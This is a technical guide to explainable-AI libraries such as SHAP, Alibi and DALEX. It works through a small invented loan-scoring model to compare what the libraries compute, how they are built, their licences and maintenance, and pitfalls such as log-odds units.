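# Explainability libraries for machine learning models and a pipeline for applying them

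## What explanation software computes, and the loan example

Explainability libraries are software that computes and displays reasons for the predictions of machine learning models. A bank that scores loan applications with such a model can use a library to find out which facts about an applicant lowered the score, how a higher salary would change it, or what would have turned a refusal into an approval. The research field behind these libraries is explainable AI (XAI). In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) trace the term back to expert systems, an older kind of AI program, and describe current work as a second wave that came with the popularity of machine learning.

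There is no agreed definition of explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several official ones. US regulatory agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's definition calls for giving the people affected by an outcome easy-to-understand information on how the system arrived at it. A library can do most of what the US definition requires, because a program can compute the relation between inputs and outputs. The OECD definition is harder to satisfy with software alone because, as Liao and Varshney point out, whether an explanation works depends on what its reader already knows and wants to do with it.

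### A trained model, and a deployed one

*ml definitions*, part of the manuscript of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025), defines a model as the learned program that maps inputs to predictions. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a list of features, the recorded facts about a case, and returns an output. A loan model typically returns a score, which the lender compares with a threshold to reach a decision. A separate program, the learning algorithm, produces the function from past cases during training.

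A model is deployed once its developers have stopped changing it and an organisation acts on its outputs for new cases in ways that affect people. An explanation at this stage describes the model's current function. The explanation may show that the function is bad, but does not fix it. If the developers retrain the model, they get a new function, and the old explanations may no longer hold.

### The loan example

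The running example from here on is a small loan model, constructed for this reference. No lender uses it. It has three features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- H is 1 if the applicant's salary is above £20,000.
- N is 1 if the applicant has no missed payment.
- P is 1 if the applicant has a permanent contract.

The score is

0.1 + 0.2H + 0.2N + 0.4HN

and the lender approves a loan when the score is 0.5 or more. P does not appear in the formula, so there are only four possible scores:

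| H (salary above £20,000) | N (no missed payment) | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |

All eight combinations of H, N and P are equally common among applicants. The mean score is therefore (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.4, and the lender approves a quarter of applications.

The applicant whose case needs explaining has a salary above £20,000 (H = 1), a missed payment (N = 0) and a permanent contract (P = 1). The score is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is 0.1 below the mean and 0.2 below the threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. Some methods explain the distance from the mean, and others explain the refusal.

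The interaction term 0.4HN makes the example useful. It adds to the score only when both conditions hold, so a salary above £20,000 adds 0.2 for somebody with a missed payment and 0.6 for somebody without one. Salary therefore has no single effect on the score, and two sound methods can return different numbers for it. The contract, P, has no influence on the score, so any explanation that gives it some is wrong about this model, even if a loan officer would find it plausible.

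The features in the loan example are similar to those in a story in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) about Jane, a data scientist who builds loan-approval models. One of the rules she extracts concerns a salary above £20,000 and no missed payments, and elsewhere in the paper a permanent contract would have reversed a refusal. The formula and the population are invented, and the features in this population are independent of each other. In a real population, people with permanent contracts probably earn more, so H and P would be correlated. Some methods assume that features are independent, which Belle and Papantonis regard as a strong assumption. Those methods will therefore look better on the loan example than they might on a bank's own data.

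### Transparent and opaque models

A transparent model is one a person can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a sum of one-feature curves. An opaque model, such as a large tree ensemble or a neural network, is too complex to read this way. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications. Other writers call transparent models "interpretable by design" and opaque ones "black boxes".

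Belle and Papantonis distinguish three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation unaided. It is decomposable if a person can explain each of its parts (inputs, parameters, computations), even when the whole is too long to follow. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can at least use mathematics to analyse the procedure that produces the output. Models of the same type can reach different levels. For example, a decision tree is simulatable if it has only a few splits, but not if it is very long. A neural network with no hidden layers (no intermediate steps between input and output) could be simple enough to simulate, though it has little practical use. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's book, is stricter about the highest level and would call only the simplest models, such as very short trees, entirely interpretable. It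 notes, however, that a person can still read a regression with hundreds of features one coefficient at a time.

The loan model is simulatable, so nobody needs software to explain it, but it is useful for testing explanation methods. One can run a method as if the model were opaque and compare the result with the table above, which would not be available for a real opaque model.

The libraries mostly produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed from a model after training. Liao and Varshney warn that most post-hoc techniques involve approximation. Several fit a surrogate model, a simple model trained to copy the predictions of the opaque one, and present the surrogate as the explanation. The surrogate can miss unusual cases or misstate what the original computed. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and some methods put it at more risk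 than others. *Methods Overview* notes that some methods just report the model's own outputs for altered inputs. For example, the loan model would return 0.9 if the refused applicant had no missed payment, which can be checked with one query and no estimation. Methods that divide a prediction among the features add a further calculation to the model's own, so the chapter expresses more doubt about using them to justify high-stakes decisions.

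### Local or global, model-agnostic or model-specific

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population. Both can be correct even when they differ. If the refused applicant's salary fell below £20,000, the score would drop by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. The same change would lower the score by 0.4 on average across all applicants, because half of them have no missed payment and would lose 0.6. A lender who quoted the global figure to this applicant would overstate the effect of salary on their score by a factor of two.

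The other distinction is about access to the model. A model-agnostic method only sends inputs to the model and collects its outputs. *Methods Overview* describes the common recipe as sampling from the data, intervening on the sample, getting the model's predictions for the altered cases, and aggregating the results. On the loan model, one could take one applicant of each of the eight kinds, flip P for each, query the model again and average the changes in score. Every change is zero, so eight pairs of queries are enough to show that the contract does not affect the score, without access to the formula.

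A model-specific method uses the model's internal structure, such as the splits in a tree ensemble or the gradients of a neural network (how fast the output changes as each input changes). For the loan model, this would mean inspecting the formula and seeing that P is absent. According to Belle and Papantonis, model-agnostic methods let a team compare quite different models on the same terms, but they often rely on assumptions and approximations to be that general. Model-specific methods can be more efficient, but fewer software packages are available for them.

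Neither distinction is strict. *Methods Overview* gives the example of linear regression, where multiplying each feature value by its coefficient and subtracting that feature's average effect produces Shapley values, a kind of attribution score that people usually class as model-agnostic.

### Five questions

In Belle and Papantonis's story, Jane ends up with an opaque model and explains one of its decisions with a popular attribution method. Her colleagues then ask questions that the method cannot answer, and she turns to a different technique for each one. Five questions cover most of what she has to explain and most of what the libraries compute.

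1. *Which features mattered?* The answer is a feature attribution, a score for each input feature saying how much it contributed to a prediction. For the refused applicant, it would divide responsibility for the score of 0.3 among salary, payment history and contract.

2. *How does the output move with a feature?* The answer is a curve, or for features with two values a pair of numbers. Jane's colleagues want to know at what salary a rejected application would become an approved one, with everything else in the application held fixed.

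3. *What would reverse the decision?* The answer is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to an input that would change the model's decision. Experts at Jane's bank disagree with one of the rejections, and she finds that a single missed payment was responsible for it.

4. *What rule holds nearby?* The answer is an anchor, an if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Jane's colleagues ask for one so that they know what to expect from similar applications in future.

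5. *Which training data mattered?* The answer is a list of past cases that had a large effect on the trained model. Jane's colleagues discover noisy records in the training set and ask whether deleting them would change the model's behaviour.

Answering the question about training data requires the past cases and some account of how the learning algorithm used them, as well as the function, which is enough to answer the other questions. The loan example defined above has a formula but no training set, so it does not yet provide enough information to answer this question.

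Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) give a more systematic list in *Questioning the AI*. They surveyed the available explanation methods, wrote down the questions each could answer, and took the list into interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM who worked on AI products. The resulting question bank has nine categories. "Why" covers the reasons behind a prediction, "What if" covers how the prediction changes with the input, "How to be that" covers changes that would produce a different prediction, and "How to still be this" covers what can change while the prediction stays the same. These four closely match the questions about features, movement, reversal and rules. "Why not" is similar to "How to be that", but Liao and Varshney separate them by purpose. A person surprised by a prediction may ask "Why not" to compare two outcomes, whereas somebody seeking a remedy needs changes that are small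 or that they can act on. "How" is the global question about the model's overall logic.

The methods behind the five questions do not cover the remaining categories, which concern the model's performance, its training data and the use of its output. An attribution for the refused applicant, for example, does not show how often the model is wrong. The data category is broader than the question about influential cases because it includes where the data came from, how much there is and whom it leaves out, all of which belong in documentation. Liao and colleagues interviewed designers at one company rather than people affected by decisions, and they did not claim that their initial list was exhaustive. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, have since compiled a bank of 112 questions that also covers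 the set-up of the analysis and the learning process.

### Who asks them

Developers ask for explanations so they can debug and improve a model. In the loan example, a developer might wonder why the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 when the second condition is met, and whether the training data support such a large increase. Attributions and curves are useful here, as is tracing a strange prediction back to a bad record.

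Risk reviewers check a model before and during use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe how this works in banking, where supervisory guidelines call for validators independent of the development team to judge whether a model is suitable and conceptually sound. Reviewers are mostly interested in the global view, meaning they care less about one refused applicant than about whether the same formula makes sense for everybody the bank lends to.

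Regulators need to determine whether a firm follows the rules, including those against unlawful discrimination, and whom to hold accountable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a supervisor is unlikely to trust an AI model's results if nobody can understand them. They also cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors on matching an explanation's depth to its audience, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

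The affected person is the one the decision is about. Liao and Varshney say that affected people aim to seek recourse or contest the outcome, and note that the EU's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" for people subject to automated decisions.

Roles like these are only a rough guide to the questions people ask. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor with a risk-assessment tool, who wants an overview of the system when starting to use it and later wants the reasons for one patient's score. Paterakis and colleagues prefer to sort people by how much they know about machine learning, and argue that data scientists have built explanation methods largely for themselves. In the loan example, a chart that breaks down the difference between 0.3 and the population mean of 0.4 is reasonable to show a developer, but the refused applicant didn't ask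 about the mean and wants to know what it would take to get the loan.

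## Which libraries exist and how to choose among them

Many packages cover some of the five questions, but none covers all of them equally well, so a team usually uses two or three. Most are written for Python, which data scientists use to build most models, and a smaller number are for R, which statisticians favour.

### A catalogue by job

Some packages implement a single method. SHAP computes Shapley values, which score each feature by averaging its marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. LIME fits a small surrogate model around a single case and takes the feature attributions from it. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for several altered versions of a case that would each change the model's decision. These packages are quick to learn, but a team that needs three methods has to learn three interfaces.

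Collections put many methods behind one interface. Alibi Explain, from the British company Seldon, is the easiest to assess in advance, because Seldon's *Introduction* lists 15 explainers with the models and data each accepts and the question it answers. They show which features matter, how a prediction changes with a feature, what would reverse it, and what rules explain it. Alibi can also find the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the one being explained, though these are not necessarily the cases that shaped the model. InterpretML, from Microsoft, explains opaque models and also trains transparent ones. IBM's AI Explainability 360 includes contrastive explanations for images, and DALEX has versions for both Python and R. OmniXAI handles the widest range of data among these collections, and Salesforce's *Welcome to OmniXAI’s documentation!* lists methods for tables,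 images, text and time series.

The team may already have scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. Its inspection module computes permutation importance (how much shuffling one feature's values worsens the model's predictions) and partial dependence (the average prediction as one feature varies). This is a limited set of methods, but a team that already has scikit-learn can use them without installing or approving anything new.

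In R, iml covers a range of model-agnostic methods. The shapr package estimates Shapley values without assuming that features are independent. Python users can call it through a wrapper, shaprpy. Norsk Regnesentral (2026), the Norwegian research institute that develops shapr, first published the wrapper on the Python Package Index in August 2025. The treeshap package handles only tree ensembles. ModelOriented's *NEWS* (2026) lists support for XGBoost, LightGBM and several other tree packages. The developers moved CatBoost support to a separate branch because the catboost package is not on CRAN, the main R archive.

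Dashboards let people who don't write code look through explanations, which are only as faithful to the model as the method that produced them. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox combines attributions and counterfactuals with error and fairness analysis. The explainerdashboard library turns a fitted model into an interactive web page. Shapash puts readable labels on attributions, and Google's Learning Interpretability Tool is strongest on language models.

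The table lists the five questions as features, movement, reversal, rule and training data. A dash marks a licence or release that a team should look up in the package's repository on the day it chooses a library.

| Library | Job | Models and data | Questions | Licence; latest release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | One method | Any model, with a fast routine for trees; tables, text, images | Features | MIT; 0.52.0 (28 May 2026) |
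| LIME | One method | Any model; tables, text, images | Features | – |
| DiCE | One method | Any model; tables | Reversal | – |
| InterpretML | Collection | Any model, plus its own transparent models; tables | Features, movement | – |
| Alibi Explain | Collection | Any model for some methods, trees or TensorFlow networks for others; tables, text, images | Features, movement, reversal, rule, similar training cases | Business Source License 1.1 since 22 January 2024, Apache 2.0 before; – |
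| AI Explainability 360 | Collection | Any model for some methods; tables, images | Features, reversal | – |
| OmniXAI | Collection | Any model for some methods, PyTorch or TensorFlow networks for others; tables, images, text, time series | Features, movement, reversal | – |
| DALEX | Collection, Python and R | Any model; tables | Features, movement | – |
| scikit-learn inspection module | Collection | scikit-learn models and compatible ones; tables | Features (global), movement | – |
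| iml | R package | Any model; tables | Features, movement | – |
| shapr | R package | Any model; tables | Features | –; Python wrapper 0.4.3 (24 January 2026) |
| treeshap | R package | Tree ensembles; tables | Features | –; 0.4.0 (24 April 2026) |
| Responsible AI Toolbox | Dashboard | Mainly tables | Features, movement, reversal, plus errors and fairness | – |
| explainerdashboard | Dashboard | scikit-learn models and compatible ones; tables | Features, movement | – |
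| Shapash | Dashboard | Mainly tables | Features | – |
| Learning Interpretability Tool | Dashboard | Neural networks and others; text, images, tables | Features, reversal | – |
| Captum | Neural networks | PyTorch networks; tables, images, text | Features, training data | – |
| Inseq | Neural networks | Language models that generate text | Features | – |
| Interpreto | Neural networks | Transformer language models | Features, internal concepts | – |
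| TransformerLens | Neural networks | Transformer language models | None of the five; exposes internal activations | – |
| Quantus | Evaluation | Mainly attributions for neural networks | None of the five; scores explanations | – |

Library developers also publish comparisons with rival libraries, but these go out of date. Salesforce's comparison marks Alibi as lacking partial dependence, but Seldon's current list of Alibi's methods includes it. It's safer to check each candidate's own documentation.

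### What the tools leave unanswered

Paterakis and colleagues provide the only broad survey here of what such tools can answer. They checked 23 tools against their bank of 112 questions. Ten are open-source explanation tools, including Alibi, AI Explainability 360, DALEX, OmniXAI and the Responsible AI Toolbox. Four are commercial explanation products, and nine are AutoML systems, which build models automatically. The survey records which questions each tool can answer and scores the tool on each topic by the percentage of that topic's questions it can answer.

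The bank divides as follows:

| Topic | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Data | 21 |
| Analysis set-up | 11 |
| Learning process | 19 |
| Model output | 17 |
| Model quality | 17 |
| Advice on fixing problems | 27 |

Coverage stayed low even when Paterakis and colleagues took the best tool in each category for each topic. The open-source explanation tools concentrate on model output and often fall short on data, learning process and model quality, while the commercial ones do better on data. None of the 14 explanation tools covers any question about the analysis set-up, such as why the developers chose a particular measure of success. No tool in any category covers any of the 27 questions about advice, which include whether the model handles missing data properly and how to fix it if not.

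The totals are low partly because of how the question bank was put together. Only 17 questions concern model output, which is what explanation libraries are meant to explain, and the authors say they do not expect such tools to do well on set-up or training. The 27 advice questions describe an assistant, built on a language model, that the same paper proposes and has not yet tested with users. Three of the five authors also work at JADBio, which sells one of the rated AutoML systems, though they declare no competing interests. Scoring zero on questions it wasn't designed to answer is not a good reason for a lender to reject DALEX.

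The individual gaps are more useful than the totals. Almost no tool in the survey can identify the training cases that most influenced a prediction, so the fifth question is the hardest to answer with off-the-shelf software. According to the survey, hardly any tool can find interactions between features either, such as the 0.4HN term in the loan example. The survey may undercount these tools, since Seldon lists a method called partial dependence variance that measures how much features interact. A team that needs this should check a tool's documentation before ruling it out.

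None of the 23 tools looks for patterns in missing data. Suppose a bank has no payment history for most people who recently moved to the country, and its software records N = 0 for all of them. An attribution would correctly show that N lowered their scores, but not that their payment history was missing. None of the tools tests whether some groups consistently get worse predictions either, although the Responsible AI Toolbox has error analysis and fairness methods that would help. Analysts have to check for both problems with ordinary data analysis before they explain any predictions.

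The survey leaves out SHAP, LIME and InterpretML, three of the best-known packages, and describes the tools roughly as they stood in December 2024.

### Model type, data type, question

The type of model rules out the most libraries, so it makes sense to start there. According to Seldon, Alibi's Tree SHAP works on XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, scikit-learn and PySpark trees. Alibi's integrated gradients method, which attributes a neural network's output to its inputs, needs a TensorFlow network. A team using PyTorch, the other main framework, would need another library for that method.

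A method labelled "black-box" may not work with every model. Three of Alibi's counterfactual methods can work without access to the model's internals, but they still require the model to be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly as the inputs change. They therefore don't suit tree ensembles, whose output changes in jumps. A small rise in salary, for example, usually leaves the score the same, but the score jumps if the rise crosses a split. Of Alibi's counterfactual methods, only the one based on reinforcement learning accepts any model.

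The choice of library also depends on the model's task. Alibi offers anchors and counterfactuals only for classification, where the output is a category. The loan model returns a score, so a developer would first have to wrap it in a short function that returns the decision.

The choice also depends on the type of data. Several of Alibi's methods, including accumulated local effects (a curve method designed for correlated features), accept only numerical features. Such a curve makes sense for salary but not for type of contract. The type of data can also affect which models a method accepts. In OmniXAI, SHAP works with any model on tabular data, but needs a PyTorch or TensorFlow model for images and a transformer for text. Of the seven libraries that Salesforce compares, only OmniXAI has SHAP or counterfactuals for time series.

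The team should then check which of the remaining packages it can use to answer the questions people will actually ask. A team that starts with a familiar attribution package may discover later, as Jane did, that colleagues wanted something else. Each question needs at least one package that can be used to answer it for this model and this data. If a question has none, the team should say so early, because the remedy may be a different model.

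### Licence

*shap 0.51.0* (Lundberg, 2026) lists SHAP's licence as MIT, which lets a firm use, change and sell the software as long as it keeps the copyright notice. Most teams don't need to think further about a licence like this.

Seldon published Alibi under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, until 22 January 2024, when it moved the library to the Business Source License 1.1. Anybody can still read the code, but Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* limit free use to non-production purposes, with a narrow exception for non-profit educational institutions. Seldon (2024) said it wanted to gain more control over how others commercialised its work and "reduce the threat of others benefitting from our efforts". In 2024 it charged £15,000 a year for production use of Alibi Explain together with Alibi Detect, its package for spotting outliers and changes in data.

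Alibi is free to try, but using it in production requires a commercial licence. Production use includes a lender explaining real refusals with it. Many lists of open-source tools still include Alibi, so the licence requirement is easy to miss.

The lender could avoid the fee in two ways, neither very attractive. It could use the older versions, which remain under Apache 2.0 because the change applied to future releases, but they are now nearly three years old. It could also wait for newer versions, which may become open in time. Seldon's licence for Core 1, its software for running models, converts each version to Apache 2.0 four years after release. If Alibi's licence has the same clause, versions from early 2024 would become open in early 2028.

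TrueFoundry, a San Francisco company that sells infrastructure for AI systems, announced in June 2026 that it had acquired Seldon. It presented the deal mainly as a way for Seldon's customers to adopt TrueFoundry's platform. A new owner can change prices and terms, so any team that wants Alibi in production should get a current offer in writing and not budget on the 2024 price.

### Maintenance

Developers rarely announce that they have abandoned a package, so a team has to infer it from the release history, open issues and dependencies, each of which can be misleading.

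The date of the last release is the easiest thing to check. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.50.0 in November 2025, 0.51.0 in March 2026 and 0.52.0 in May 2026, so the project is clearly active. Treeshap released version 0.3.1 in January 2024 and version 0.4.0 only in April 2026, 27 months later. Someone checking in March 2026 could reasonably have concluded that it was abandoned. The new release fixed the connection to XGBoost, so users of recent XGBoost versions may have had trouble in the meantime. A long gap doesn't prove that a package is abandoned, but it is a reason to test the package against current versions of its dependencies.

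Open issues are problems and requests that users have filed and nobody has closed. Popular packages always have plenty, so the trend matters more than the number. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, counted 149 for Alibi on 29 October 2024, when the code had not changed since July. On 4 September 2025 it counted 155, and the code had changed that same day. Alibi was evidently not abandoned in September 2025, but its backlog had not shrunk in ten months. These figures predate the sale of Seldon, so they are weak evidence about Alibi's future.

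A library's dependencies often show more clearly whether it is being maintained. Many packages set an upper limit on the versions of other packages they accept, and their developers have to keep raising it. In the release that introduced its new licence, Alibi's developers raised the limit on SHAP from 0.43.0 to 0.44.0 and made similar changes for TensorFlow and other packages. SHAP has since reached 0.52.0. If nobody has raised the limit again, anyone who installs Alibi's SHAP methods has to use a version of SHAP from 2023.

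SHAP added support for Python 3.12 in version 0.45.0 and for NumPy 2, the current generation of Python's main numerical library, in version 0.46.0. An old version of SHAP can therefore keep an environment on older versions of Python and NumPy, which holds back every other package installed there. A quick test of a candidate library is to install it alongside the latest version of the team's modelling package. If the installer refuses or quietly downgrades many other packages, the candidate is out of date.

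It is unclear whether Salesforce still maintains OmniXAI, because the documentation mentions plans for more methods but includes no release date. Until a team has found recent releases and run the installation test, it should assume that it would have to maintain OmniXAI itself.

A neglected library can recover. According to a change log reproduced by Safety, a service that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities, SHAP's maintainers merged in a community fork, a separate copy that other developers had been improving. The merge happened before October 2023. People usually start a fork when changes to the original have stalled, so SHAP's development had probably stalled too. In March 2024 its maintainers were still asking for more people to join them. One contributor made three of the five changes in version 0.50.0, but more than twenty new contributors worked on version 0.52.0.

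Upgrading an actively developed package can also cause problems. SHAP 0.45.0 changed the type of object it returns for models with several outputs, which could break code written for earlier versions. Version 0.50.0 dropped Python 3.9 and 3.10. But putting off upgrades can leave wrong numbers in place. SHAP lists a fix in version 0.47.1 for incorrect Shapley values when tree models from newer scikit-learn versions were given missing data. A team that had upgraded scikit-learn but not SHAP could have been giving applicants wrong reasons without seeing any error message. For a deployed model, it's best to pin the exact version of every package and read the release notes to decide when to upgrade.

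### A choice for a gradient-boosted loan model

Suppose a lender replaces the three-feature formula with an XGBoost model trained on its own records. XGBoost is a package for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The features are salary in pounds, number of missed payments and type of contract. The lender works in Python, and its staff will ask all five questions.

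The model is a tree ensemble, so the fast tree routines in SHAP and Alibi work on it. Packages for neural networks don't, and neither do methods that need a smooth output, including most of Alibi's counterfactual methods.

The data table has two numerical features and one categorical feature, the contract. Because the contract is categorical, the lender can't use accumulated local effects for it. SHAP added categorical splits to its main tree code in version 0.49.0, but its GPU code still rejects XGBoost models that handle categories natively and use the scikit-learn interface. The lender should use the main tree code or convert the contract to a yes/no column before training.

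SHAP can divide a refused applicant's score among salary, payments and contract. The scikit-learn inspection module can plot the average score against salary, since XGBoost offers a compatible interface. DiCE can search for changes that would reverse a refusal. Alibi is the only package in the catalogue with anchors, and it could also handle attributions, curves and reversals. No package in the catalogue has a ready way to trace influential training cases in a tree ensemble, so the lender would have to retrain the model without the suspect records and compare the results.

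The lender would probably do better with SHAP, scikit-learn and DiCE than with Alibi, provided that DiCE's licence and release history pass the same checks. Alibi would cover four of the questions in one package, but explaining live refusals is production use, so the lender would need a commercial licence from a supplier that has just been sold. The lender could still try Alibi's anchors on a test copy of the model before launch, if the licence holder agrees that this counts as non-production use. If staff come to rely on the anchor rules, £15,000 a year may be a reasonable price for the licence.

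Maintenance is another reason to choose SHAP. Version 0.52.0 includes fixes for XGBoost models, and the project has published releases regularly for the past year. A future upgrade could still change the explanations without anybody noticing.

The lender can use the small loan model to guard against this. It trains a second XGBoost model on the eight combinations of H, N and P until the model reproduces the four known scores, then runs SHAP on the refused applicant with those eight combinations as background data. The attributions should add up to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the contract's attribution should be zero, apart from rounding. If either number is wrong after an upgrade, the lender keeps the old version until it knows why.

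## How the libraries are built

Most explanation libraries have the same four parts, though the names vary. A wrapper gives the model a uniform prediction function, which accepts a table with one row per case and returns either one number for each row or one number per class for each row. An explainer object combines that function with data and an explanation method. When the analyst passes it a case, the explainer returns an explanation object, which stores the computed values and some of the settings used to compute them. A display layer draws charts from the explanation object.

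Model-agnostic methods rely on a wrapper that lets them treat a random forest, a neural network and a hand-written formula alike. *permshap*, an R function for Shapley values, takes the model, the rows to explain, the background rows and a prediction function as separate arguments. The prediction function defaults to R's standard `predict`. shapiq, a Python package, splits the explainer further, into an imputer that fills in hidden features and an approximator that estimates the values.

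Because the parts are separate, a team can redraw a chart without recomputing anything, or change the method without modifying the model. But each part accepts any table of roughly the right shape, so a mistake in connecting them often produces a plausible chart and no error message.

### One call through SHAP

In pseudocode, explaining the refused applicant takes a few lines:

```
def score(rows):                        # the wrapper
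    h, n = rows[:, 0], rows[:, 1]
    return 0.1 + 0.2*h + 0.2*n + 0.4*h*n

background = table of all eight combinations of H, N, P
applicant  = table with the single row 1, 0, 1

explainer   = shap.Explainer(score, background)
explanation = explainer(applicant)
shap.plots.waterfall(explanation[0])
```

The second argument of `shap.Explainer` is a masker, the component that hides features. SHAP's documentation also allows a plain table of background data, from which SHAP builds the masker. A masker receives one row and a list of the features to leave visible. It returns copies of the row with the other features' values replaced by values from the background data. The model scores the copies and SHAP averages the results. If only the refused applicant's salary is visible, the masker returns eight rows with H = 1 and every combination of N and P. Half of them score 0.3 and half 0.9, so the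 average is 0.6.

SHAP also chooses the algorithm, because the call leaves that setting on "auto". The code in SHAP's *_explainer.py*, as it stood before version 0.47, first looks for a method that uses the model's structure, checking for a linear model, then a tree model, then a sum of one-feature functions. If none of these fits, it uses a model-agnostic method. With an ordinary background table, that means exact calculation for up to ten features and a sampling method called permutation for more. Later releases may have different limits. The loan function is an ordinary Python function with three features, so it gets the exact calculation. There are eight ways to hide or show three features, each with eight background rows, so the model scores at most 64 rows.

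A lender with an XGBoost model must pass SHAP the model object itself to use the fast tree routine. If the lender wraps the model in a function first, SHAP can't detect the trees and treats the model as a black box. The results may still be correct, but they take longer to compute, and with many features they become estimates.

The explainer works through the rows one at a time and packs the results into an `Explanation` object. For the refused applicant, the main fields are:

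| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| `values` | 0.15, −0.25, 0 |
| `base_values` | 0.4 |
| `data` | 1, 0, 1 |
| `feature_names` | Feature 0, Feature 1, Feature 2 |

The values are the Shapley values of salary, payment history and contract. The base value is the model's average output over the background data. These four numbers add up to the score: 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.3. The feature names are generic because the pseudocode uses a table without column names.

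The `data` field is easy to misread. According to SHAP's reference page, it holds the rows being explained. But SHAP's *Migrating to the new “Explanation” API* describes the object as including the background dataset. The example on that page uses the same table for the explained rows and the background, so the output doesn't show which one the field holds. The object records the base value of 0.4 but not which applicants were averaged to get it, so a team that wants to reproduce an explanation also has to save the background data.

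Other fields are optional. `display_data` holds a readable version of the inputs, so a chart can show "permanent" where the model received a 1. `error_std` holds a standard error for each value, if the algorithm estimates one. The object also keeps a history of operations such as averaging or taking absolute values, which the plotting functions use to label their axes.

Before version 0.36.0, the usual call was `explainer.shap_values(X)`, which returns only the SHAP values. It still works, and many tutorials use it, but code that uses it has to track the base value and feature names separately.

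### Five other designs

DALEX goes furthest in running every method through one object. The analyst creates a single explainer from the model, a data table, the true outcomes and, if necessary, a prediction function, then uses it to compute attributions, curves and importance scores. This makes it hard to accidentally compute attributions and curves in different units, and easy to plot two models together. But an error in the prediction function affects every result, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. A uniform prediction function also hides the model's structure, which makes fast model-specific routines awkward to use.

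InterpretML separates transparent models from explainers of opaque ones. The analyst trains a transparent model and calls its own methods for local and global explanations, which come straight from the model's terms. For an opaque model, the analyst creates an explainer from the trained model and some data. A third-party summary by Tessl shows this pattern in the class for tree ensembles, which takes a trained model and background data and has a method called `explain_local`. The same functions display both kinds of explanation, so a team can easily check whether a transparent model would give similar explanations. Transparent models from other packages are harder to use. A team with a small decision tree, for example, usually has to retrain it through InterpretML or treat it as opaque.

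Alibi divides the work into three steps modelled on scikit-learn. Alibi's *Getting Started* demonstrates them with an anchor explainer for a flower classifier. The analyst initialises the explainer with a prediction function, fits it to the training data and calls `explain` on one case. Fitting prepares the explainer and does not change the model. The result has two dictionaries, one for the explanation and one for metadata. In the example, the explanation holds a rule about petal and sepal width, its precision (0.98) and its coverage (0.32, the share of cases to which the rule applies). The metadata include the precision the search had to reach (0.95), so a reviewer can check that setting later without the original code.

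Alibi's steps are less uniform than they look. Seldon's *TreeSHAP* describes one variant whose `fit` takes no data and another whose `fit` needs a reference table. The dictionaries' keys also differ by method, so code that reads an anchor can't read a Shapley value. Seldon points users to SHAP's own plots for charts of Shapley values.

The classes of AI Explainability 360 follow the modelling process. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes separate base classes for explaining a dataset, training a transparent model, explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model. Post-hoc explanations have different classes for black-box (model-agnostic) and white-box (model-specific) methods. A researcher with a new algorithm can see where it belongs and inherit the right interface. The structure can also include explanations that involve no model, such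 as a selection of representative cases from a dataset.

The class structure is less convenient for somebody who starts with a question. Arya and colleagues provide a separate decision tree for such users, which they acknowledge doesn't match the class structure exactly. They follow it for Bob, a loan applicant who wants to know why he was refused and what he could change, and arrive at the Contrastive Explanations Method. But the library implements that method as a white-box class, and the decision tree doesn't take into account what kind of model the bank has. A bank that uses a tree ensemble could follow the advice and find that the recommended class doesn't work on its model.

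OmniXAI uses one interface for many methods. In Salesforce's income example, the analyst creates a `TabularExplainer` with a list of method names, a model, training data and a preprocessing function. One call then returns all the local explanations and another returns the global ones, ready for a dashboard. To add a method, the analyst adds its name to the list. This simplicity makes important choices easy to overlook. In the same example, the instruction that keeps the counterfactual search from changing a person's sex or race is in a nested dictionary of extra parameters. An analyst who adds the method's name but forgets the dictionary could recommend a change the person can't make.

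### Log-odds in place of a probability

Many classifiers compute log-odds internally and convert them to a probability at the end. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the loan score is a probability, 0.3 becomes −0.847 and the threshold of 0.5 becomes 0. The same model and background data then give two sets of attributions:

| Unit | Base value | Salary | Payment history | Contract | Total |
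| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.400 | +0.150 | −0.250 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Log-odds | −0.424 | +0.887 | −1.310 | 0 | −0.847 |

Both rows are correct, but a staff member who reads the second as probabilities would conclude that a missed payment lowers the chance of approval by 131 percentage points. Smaller log-odds are more dangerous because they look like reasonable probabilities. The proportions also differ between the rows, with salary offsetting 60% of the missed payment's effect in the first and 68% in the second.

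The default unit of SHAP values depends on the model. According to SHAP's documentation for trees, the values are in log-odds for an XGBoost classifier and in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. A team that compares the two models' values could be comparing different units without knowing it. SHAP can explain an XGBoost probability directly, but only if the analyst supplies background data.

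The test is to compare the total with the number that the lender's decision uses:

```
assert base_value + sum(values) ≈ decision_score(applicant)
```

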